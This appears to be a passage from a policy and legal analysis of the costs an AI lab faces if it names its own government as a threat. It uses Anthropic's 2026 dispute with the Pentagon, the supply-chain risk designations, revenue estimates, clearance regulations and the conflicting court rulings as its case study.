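| SpaceX | $1.1 billion from NASA alone | $15.5 billion expected for 2025 | 7% |

The OpenAI and Alphabet rows leave out the companies' other government sales. Google also shares a Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Even if Google received a quarter of that over the contract's five and a half years, it would earn about $400 million a year, or 0.1 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

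The SpaceX figures are Musk's estimates from June 2025, and they exclude the military. Two months earlier, the Space Force had assigned the company 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion over several years. SpaceX has good reason to worry about losing such work, because President Trump threatened during a public quarrel in June 2025 to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies (Fortune, 2025).

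xAI was an exception among the labs. Press reports put its revenue at about $107 million for the third quarter of 2025, so $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have been nearly a quarter of its income. Now that it belongs to SpaceX, its defense agreement is a much smaller part of the whole company's revenue. But the parent has launch contracts to protect, and a statement by the AI division could put those at risk. Leaving xAI aside, the first premise of the argument, that a lab depends on defense revenue, is weak.

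### Where else the government can hurt a lab

The most obvious indirect loss is business from defense contractors. The statute used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk lets defense agencies exclude bidders whose products or services include the designated technology, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Anthropic argued that this applies only where a customer uses Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. On that reading, an aircraft maker would have to stop using Claude in its work on a fighter jet but could still use it to design airliners.

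A contractor may not want to rely on that distinction, because it would have to show which teams used the product and for what, and switching everyone to a rival model could be cheaper. Booth reported in early March 2026 that defense contractors were already dropping Anthropic's technology. Anthropic told a court it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, although its Pentagon contract was capped at $200 million.

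Anthropic could lose commercial revenue quickly. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, The Indian Express reports, and many of them can spend less without canceling anything. Its five largest customers supplied about 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, an average of roughly 4 percent each. Losing one of them would probably cost Anthropic more than losing all its government contracts.

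A lab also buys from companies that need the government's goodwill. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. All three have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion more on computing from a SpaceX subsidiary, but after early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The subsidiary could cancel under pressure from the Pentagon, but officials would have to press hard because it would lose a very large customer.

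The federal government has other powers over a lab, whether or not the lab sells to the military. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and can restrict exports of models, as it did to Anthropic in June. Other agencies can delay permits for data centers on federal land or near protected waters, and federal regulators help set the terms on which large users connect to the power grid. Local authorities and power companies also have a say in permits and grid connections, so using them to retaliate would be slower and clumsier than issuing an export order.

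Investors may react before customers do. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors when its talks with the Pentagon failed, half of it in the previous month. A lab that spends heavily on computing needs to keep raising money. If the dispute made new capital more expensive, that could cost the lab more than the lost government sales, even if every commercial customer stayed.

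### A worked example

The expected loss from naming the government can be written as

expected loss = *p* × (*D* + *I*),

where *p* is the added probability of retaliation, *D* is the direct government revenue at risk and *I* is the indirect revenue at risk. The example below covers one year. Every figure is an assumption, although the total revenue is close to Anthropic's recent scale.

| Assumption | Value |
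|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion |
| Direct government revenue, *D* | $200 million |
| Added chance of retaliation, *p* | 10% |
| Revenue from customers with defense contracts | $6 billion |
| Loss if these customers drop the product only in defense work | 5% of that, or $300 million |
| Loss if many of them leave entirely | 50% of that, or $3 billion |
| Share of remaining revenue that an export order could halt | 60% |

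The table below applies the same 10 percent chance to five kinds of retaliation.

| What the lab loses | Revenue lost | Expected loss | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts only | $0.2 billion | $20 million | 0.05% |
| Direct contracts, and contractors' defense work | $0.5 billion | $50 million | 0.13% |
| Direct contracts, and half of contractors' business | $3.2 billion | $320 million | 0.8% |
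| The same, plus an export order lasting one month | $5.0 billion | $504 million | 1.3% |
| The same, plus an export order lasting a year | $25.3 billion | $2.5 billion | 6.3% |

If only direct revenue counts, the lab can easily afford to name its government. If contractors leave too, the expected loss is 16 times as large, but still below 1 percent of revenue. Only a long export order makes the cost serious. Palantir, with the same 10 percent chance of losing its US government sales, would face an expected loss of about $190 million, or about 4 percent of its revenue, even if no other customer left.

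A canceled contract is more likely than a year-long export order. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing the direct contracts, a 3 percent chance that contractors leave as well, and a 1 percent chance that a year-long export order comes on top of both. The expected loss is then 10 percent of $0.2 billion, plus 3 percent of $3 billion, plus 1 percent of $22.1 billion, or about $331 million. Two-thirds of that comes from the 1 percent chance, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be about $132 million.

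When a customer leaves, a lab's profit normally falls by less than its revenue because the lab saves computing costs. Anthropic would save less, because it must pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not. A lab short of computing power could sell the freed capacity to someone else, but an export order would make that difficult because it would shut out the replacement customers too.

The export order is the biggest item in this calculation, and it has nothing to do with being a defense supplier. After the June restrictions, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that they could have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. If fear of the government keeps labs quiet, giving up defense work would remove only a small part of that fear.

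### How a company gets a clearance

A lab can sell ordinary software to the government without a facility clearance. It needs one if its own staff must handle classified information under a contract. Title 32, Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the industrial security regulation, sets out the process:

1. An agency or a cleared contractor sponsors the company for work that requires classified access.
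2. The company submits records of its ownership and management, discloses its foreign ties, and signs a security agreement with the government.
3. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most defense contractors, checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. It may require safeguards, such as keeping a foreign investor away from classified work.
4. The company's senior manager and the officials in charge of security and insider threats obtain personal clearances.
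5. DCSA decides whether to clear the company, and up to what level of secrecy.

Employees go through a separate process. The company nominates someone who needs access for a particular job, and that person answers detailed questions about finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal history. The government investigates and decides whether the person is eligible. The company then gives eligible employees access only to what their work requires. Intelligence agencies require additional approval for their most sensitive programs.

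Labs depend more on cleared staff as they move onto classified networks. OpenAI says cleared employees are "in the loop" under its February agreement, according to Fortune (2026). The Intercept reports that the contract also allows OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. Anthropic relied more on partners such as Palantir. If a lab works through a cleared partner, its model can stay in use after the lab loses its own clearance, at least until the customer objects.

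### What a cleared company must report

A cleared company must tell the government about changes in its ownership and leadership, and about information that raises doubts about a cleared employee. It must report the loss or possible exposure of classified information, and attempts by people of any nationality to obtain such information illegally. It must also report to the FBI any suspected espionage or sabotage at its sites.

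A cleared lab that suspected a US intelligence agency of planting someone on its staff might have to report this to another part of the same government. That could work well if the operation were unauthorized, since the FBI could investigate. But if senior officials had approved it, the report would mainly alert them to the lab's suspicions.

A cleared company has to report specified incidents whatever its published threat model contains, and it risks its clearance if it doesn't. This duty is a better answer to a procurement officer's worry that a suspicious supplier will hide problems. The officer would still have to trust the company to notice incidents and describe them honestly, but that is true of every supplier.

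### What a company loses with its clearance

Invalidation mainly blocks new classified contracts, while revocation stops a company from doing any classified work itself. The company must return or destroy its classified material, and its employees lose the access they held through the company. It can still sell to civilian agencies and private customers.

A lab that lost its Pentagon contracts would lose information as well as sales. The 2025 prototype contracts allow the Pentagon to give the labs "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", according to The Intercept. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. A lab that wants to know how foreign intelligence services might steal its models could miss these exchanges more than the money.

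For a company such as Palantir, losing its clearance could stop a large part of the business. A lab that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from all government contracts would lose some of that revenue and any future work it had hoped to win. Its other customers might take the lost clearance as a sign that the government distrusted it, which is another form of the indirect exposure in the worked example.

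### Does the regulation limit what a company may say?

Part 117 contains no rule against naming the US government in a threat model. Its narrower limits on public statements bar a cleared company from disclosing classified information or using its clearance in advertising, and require approval to publish most information about a classified contract. Contracts can add further restrictions, including on unclassified material.

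A lab could write that its controls must stop American intelligence services from copying its weights, if it relied on public information and its contracts allowed the statement. It could not cite what an agency had told it in a classified briefing. Leaked documents are also a problem, because leaked information generally stays classified and a cleared company could get into trouble for confirming it. These rules make it harder to accuse the government of a particular operation than to list it as a possible attacker.

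The regulation gives the lab limited protection, because officials still judge whether a company poses an "unacceptable risk", and courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions. The government has also targeted clearances without alleging that the company mishandled secrets. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election while head of the federal cybersecurity agency. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business, but Krebs resigned within days.

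## What did refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic?

Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million, its place on the military's networks and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in other business because it refused the Pentagon's terms. The estimated loss of other business is by far the largest, and nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic limited how it could use Claude and publicly defended those limits. Anthropic had not listed the government as a threat, so the case applies only by analogy to a supplier that does.

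### From agreement to ultimatum

When the Pentagon awarded the agreement in July 2025, Anthropic's usage policy, with an addendum for government customers, already barred several uses of Claude, including lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, the department did not object to these limits. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The brief is one side's account, though it cites documents in the court record for most of its claims.

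In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its policy but kept two limits. It would not allow fully autonomous weapons, because an error by Claude could kill soldiers or civilians. It also would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, because the law had not caught up with what AI can do with huge amounts of personal data. A promise to obey the law would not rule out either use where the law permits it.

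Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude, then gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take Claude for the military. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the department would be calling Claude too dangerous to keep while also claiming that it couldn't do without it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and said the department was free to choose another supplier.

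President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing.

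The negotiations continued anyway. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's main negotiator, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice, dated March 3, that Hegseth had designated it under two laws. A March 6 memo gave the department and its contractors 180 days to stop using Claude in Pentagon work, a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. The department also canceled the $200 million agreement but did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

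### What followed, and what had another cause

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in Washington and California | Direct |
| March 26 | A California judge temporarily blocks one designation | Direct |
| June | The Commerce Department restricts exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifts the restrictions late in the month | Unproven |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic | Direct |
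| September 25 | The Washington appeals court upholds the other designation, 2–1 | Direct |
| By early October | The Federal Trade Commission investigates AI companies, including Anthropic | None shown; the inquiry covers the industry |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | Direct |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing | Direct |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | None |

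The full court had not decided by November 20 whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The June export restrictions are the hardest to classify. The administration cited national-security risks, according to *Anthropic Lists on Nasdaq With $1.5 Trillion Valuation Amid Government Standoff*, an article from the aggregator Head Topics that conflates the restrictions with the Pentagon dispute. But a different department imposed the restrictions and lifted them within weeks, while the Pentagon's designation stayed in force. Officials had a separate reason to worry about Mythos. In May, Michael called an earlier Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding weaknesses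 in software.

Hegseth encouraged people to connect the restrictions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune reported that while Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the restrictions, he posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out "forever". The post shows that he welcomed the restrictions, but not that he caused them. Other parts of the government were less hostile by the autumn, and Mint reported that Trump had dinner with Amodei in late September.

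### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that might withhold its product during an operation. In a memo explaining the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" and could disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. He also cited the company's "hostility in negotiations" and its chief executive's public statements.

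This worry is reasonable because an AI company trains its model to refuse some requests, while the makers of most military equipment, such as rifles, have no say over how soldiers use it. Outsiders can't find every refusal by inspecting the model's weights. An officer might plan an operation around Claude and discover halfway through that it won't do one of the steps. The next version might refuse something that the current one does. The danger was greater in February because Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems at the time.

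As evidence for this, the government pointed to cases in which Claude had supposedly refused its requests, although Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after the military installed it. Anthropic says it has no access to the model at that point and cannot see how the military uses it. Its influence therefore comes from training and any updates it supplies. The government tests each version before using it, which should reveal many refusals, but it cannot test every request a soldier might make.

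Officials also objected to a private company deciding what the military may do. Trump made this point crudely in his remark about the Constitution. A more serious version is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic only decides what to sell. That answer is more convincing when the department has other suppliers, as it did by May.

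Michael gave a broader reason on CNBC on November 20, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so the Pentagon's weapons makers could not use Claude for their work. These limits go well beyond the two that Anthropic says it insisted on. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary terms, which it had offered to relax for the military.

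The reliability argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. It also explains why the Pentagon would keep contractors from building Claude into military systems. It doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells the Pentagon fuel shouldn't do business with Anthropic. Officials also didn't always treat Claude as an urgent danger. They planned to keep using it for up to six months, and the military used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Some continued use is consistent with a real concern, though, because a military can't replace important software immediately.

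A supplier that refuses the government's terms should expect to lose the contract, a loss Anthropic knowingly accepted. It should also expect losses from whatever else officials do in response, which are much harder to budget for.

### The losses Anthropic can point to

The canceled agreement was a small loss, worth at most $200 million, or 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

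Anthropic's position in the military market was worth more. The company had been the first leading AI lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By mid-June, Fortune reported, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Even if Anthropic wins in court, it will return to a market with eight other approved suppliers.

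The designation also affects Anthropic's customers. Contractors had until early September to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and they have to look for indirect uses, such as a Claude model inside another company's software. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says they should still expect requests to certify the removal, reviews of their suppliers and orders to remove Anthropic products. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ban does not cover their other work or the federal government as a whole.

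### The billions it says it lost

In sworn statements in March, Anthropic's executives estimated that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic also said that more than 100 enterprise customers had asked about the designation. That doesn't mean they cancelled, and many may only have wanted something to show their lawyers. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, but acknowledged that Anthropic had "documented some potentially significant financial losses".

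By November, Anthropic was saying that exclusion from military contracts had already cost it billions in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article based on reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. The figure is the company's own, and no court has awarded damages based on it.

The prospectus is more cautious, warning only that such losses are possible, and Reuters' account of the filing gives no amount. A company asking a judge for urgent relief has to show serious harm, so it has a reason to estimate high, while one selling shares has to disclose the risk but doesn't want to frighten buyers with a large number it can't calculate precisely. The losses could be anywhere between a few hundred million dollars and several billion.

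### Growth after the designation

During the dispute, Anthropic's annualized revenue (typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June 1, according to Particle News. Reuters, citing one source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July.

Revenue growth then slowed in the third quarter. Revenue was about $16.96 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, an increase of more than 140 percent.

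The growth figures can't rule out harm from the designation, because they don't show what Anthropic would have earned without it. If the dispute cost Anthropic $2 billion over the nine months, it would otherwise have earned $35.24 billion, and the loss was less than 6 percent. If the dispute cost $5 billion, the loss was about 13 percent. Either loss would be a lot of money, but it would not be visible in the growth of a business that more than tripled in two quarters.

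A shortage of computing power could also hide the loss. Demand had strained Anthropic's supply by June, as Particle News reported, and the company was renting capacity wherever it could. A company in that position can sell a lost customer's capacity to another customer who is waiting, so its revenue barely changes at first. But it has still lost a customer it would have wanted once the shortage ended.

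The California judge blocked part of the government's actions within a month, including Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic, so the revenue figures don't show the full effect officials intended. They also cover a short period. Military systems take years to develop, and a contractor that chose another model in 2026 may not reconsider until the next design. But the dispute may have won Anthropic some customers who admired its stand or had never heard of the company before.

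The third-quarter slowdown is also weak evidence of harm. It coincided with the contractors' deadline and the appeals court's ruling, but Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, attributes it mainly to the products. He writes that users disliked several Claude models, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer quarter.

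Anthropic could produce a better estimate by comparing customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar customers that don't. Suppose both groups spent $1 billion in the first quarter, and in the third the contractors spent $2 billion and the others $3 billion. The $1 billion gap would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost that quarter, if nothing else had affected the two groups differently. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

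Investors evidently thought the company could withstand the consequences. Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78, less than two months after the appeals court upheld the designation, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. They fell below $88 in early trading the next morning, as Michael was telling CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing. But the shares were already falling when Michael spoke, and technology stocks had been weak since early October, so his remarks may have made little difference.

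### What rivals did

Other labs took the Pentagon's business. xAI and OpenAI accepted its "all lawful uses" terms in February, and OpenAI did so on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others followed in May on similar terms.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the most useful comparison because the company says it kept limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it claims, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for requesting much of what it then accepted from OpenAI.

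The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they mostly repeat what the law already forbids, so it gave up nothing, while Anthropic wanted protection against uses that might be legal. Or officials may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to a supplier publicly refusing their terms. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract. The second matters more to a supplier deciding whether to name its government as a security threat, because it would mean that a supplier can hold a position quietly but suffer for announcing it.

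Rivals gave Anthropic little open support in the Washington case. Its April brief lists dozens of supporters, including former military officers, civil-liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. It doesn't list any rival lab as a supporter, nor does it list Microsoft, Google or Amazon, although Google and Amazon each owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic. But at least five technology trade associations filed in support. A company that sells to the Pentagon may well prefer to object through an association, because officials can't easily single it out there.

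The same companies were much bolder as investors. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, which all have Pentagon agreements for classified networks, joined a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares in November. They evidently did not expect officials to punish them for investing in a company that the Pentagon calls a national-security risk.

In October, 17 former national-security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that a developer can't promise to make its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. OpenAI's stated limits suggest that not every developer has been discouraged. But a lab can avoid trouble by never proposing a limit, and outsiders would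 not hear about it.

### Would a threat list provoke more or less?

A threat list published while the lab and the government were on good terms would probably provoke less anger than Anthropic's refusal did. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways Anthropic would not permit, and officials had a deadline and a contract to conclude. A statement that US intelligence services can steal model weights would not stop anyone from using the product. Few officials would have a reason to spend time on it unless the lab also proposed controls that interfered with their work.

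The history of Anthropic's limits supports this guess. The Pentagon had accepted them for more than a year and granted the company its clearance with them in place. It stopped accepting them only when officials wanted something they prevented. A threat list might similarly go unnoticed for years and then become a problem during an unrelated argument.

At that point, naming the government as a security threat could do more damage than a usage restriction. A company can defend a limit on autonomous weapons by saying that its model makes mistakes, which doesn't insult the customer. It would have more trouble explaining to an angry official why it had put his agency in the same category as foreign spies. Controls designed to keep US agencies out would also strengthen the argument that the military could not rely on the company.

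Officials and their allies have already used Anthropic's general statements against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the case. Anthropic was warning about the technology, including its own, and did not accuse any agency. In his memo calling Anthropic a "hostile party," Michael had to rely on the company's conduct in negotiations and its leaders' public statements. He could have made a much stronger case by quoting a security framework that listed the United States among the attackers.

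## Can a government lawfully punish a supplier for what it says?

The First Amendment forbids US officials from ending a supplier's contract because they dislike what it said, but this protection has large gaps. Officials don't have to buy from the supplier in the first place, and judges rarely question decisions about clearances. In 2026 one court found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while another found that they had excluded it for a lawful reason. A lab that listed its government as a possible attacker would have a good case if officials retaliated openly, but it would struggle to prove quieter retaliation. Even if it won, it probably couldn't recover the lost business.

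### The rule for contractors

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and often criticized its governing board, which then voted to end his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors against retaliation for their speech, much as it protects public employees. The Court applied the same principle that day in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, where an Illinois city had dropped a towing company from its list after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent.

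A contractor that sues has to show that it spoke about a matter of public concern, that the government then harmed it, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the harm. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. It can also argue that its needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. This test is called *Pickering* balancing, after a 1968 case about a schoolteacher. It gives the government more freedom toward its suppliers than toward the general public because the government, as a buyer, has work to get done.

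Officials also may not coerce private companies into punishing a speaker for them. This protection matters to an AI lab, which stands to lose much more from nervous commercial customers than from canceled government contracts. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that Vullo could criticize the group but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to punish its speech. In 2025, however, an appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo personally, ruling that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

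### What the rule doesn't cover

Umbehr already had a contract, and the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a company only bidding for one has the same protection. It had held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, can generally decide whom to deal with and on what terms. An official who awards the next contract to another company can usually point to price or performance, and may never write down that a sentence in a security framework influenced the choice.

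Clearance decisions are even harder to contest. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and then dismissed him because he couldn't do his job without one. The Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not examine the reasons for the refusal. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and deciding whether to grant one means predicting whether someone might reveal secrets, which the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to do.

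Judges disagree about how far *Egan* extends. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to consider an FBI employee's claim that the loss of his clearance violated the First Amendment. A lab that lost its clearance after an ordinary individual review might therefore fail in that court even with good evidence that the government was punishing its speech.

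### Why Anthropic won in California

Anthropic's California case concerned three government actions: Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a Pentagon procurement law. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three on March 26, 2026. On August 27 she decided the case without a trial in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated Anthropic's free-speech and due-process rights and that the designation also broke the procurement law.

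Lin drew much of her evidence from the officials' own words. When Hegseth announced the designation, he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the memo justifying it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also considered that the Pentagon had no record of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and that officials announced the penalties a day after Amodei's public refusal.

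The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. It also argued that an administration that wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought officials were working toward a deal by email while making a public example of the company. She pointed out that Anthropic's limits on military use had caused no distrust for two years, and that the private talks had stayed respectful.

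She also relied on a filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If the government had that fear, she reasoned, the company could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This seems the weakest part of her reasoning, because Anthropic's refusal of those terms might itself have made officials worry about tampering.

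Lin did not think *Pickering* balancing applied, because officials had gone well beyond choosing a supplier by telling other companies whom they could do business with. She concluded that Anthropic would win under that test too. At the hearing she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk, the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so its case rested on distrust of the company. Lin found that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly explained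 its refusal. A supplier that publishes a threat model would want to cite that finding.

Officials had also made procedural mistakes. Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who ran a different office and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment himself. The law requires letters to Congress to discuss less drastic measures, and Hegseth's did not. Better-prepared officials could avoid all these mistakes, so another lab shouldn't count on their being repeated.

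Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created by an AI supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The ruling did leave the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

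### Why it lost in Washington

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a second law on the same day, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713). A company contesting such a designation must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The court declined to suspend the designation on April 8. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought it more important not to supervise how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". They agreed to hear the case quickly.

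On September 25 the court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The judges held that the statute before them did not require a bad motive, but did not dispute Lin's view that the one before her did.

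Both laws mention sabotage and malicious functions, but the one in Lin's case ends its list with "otherwise subvert" and the other with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must also mean something malicious, given the words around it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates. Every AI lab trains its models and can update them. The law firm asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

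The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, because it thought Hegseth had acted in response to the failed negotiations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the second law also required malicious intent, and that the Pentagon therefore could not use it against Anthropic. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

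### Where the two courts disagree

| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What was under review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation | The other designation |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| How much deference is due? | A good deal, but officials need some basis for suspecting sabotage | Enough to uphold any reasonable decision |
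| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could they act before hearing from Anthropic? | No, because they had shown no urgency | Yes, because of the urgency around the Iran war |

Both courts could be right about intent, since Congress wrote two different laws and the courts reviewed different actions. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was probably the clearest evidence of punishment, and the government admitted that no statute authorized it. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure that looked more like a buyer's attempt to protect itself.

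But the courts cannot both be right about why Hegseth acted, because he made both designations on March 3, after a single dispute with Anthropic. The majority had a point that the disagreement over terms was real, and Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty. Still, it is hard to conclude that the company's speech played no part when Michael's memo cited its public statements. More plausibly, officials were motivated by both the dispute and the speech. If so, the important question is what they would have done if Anthropic had refused in private, and Lin examined that question more closely than the majority did.

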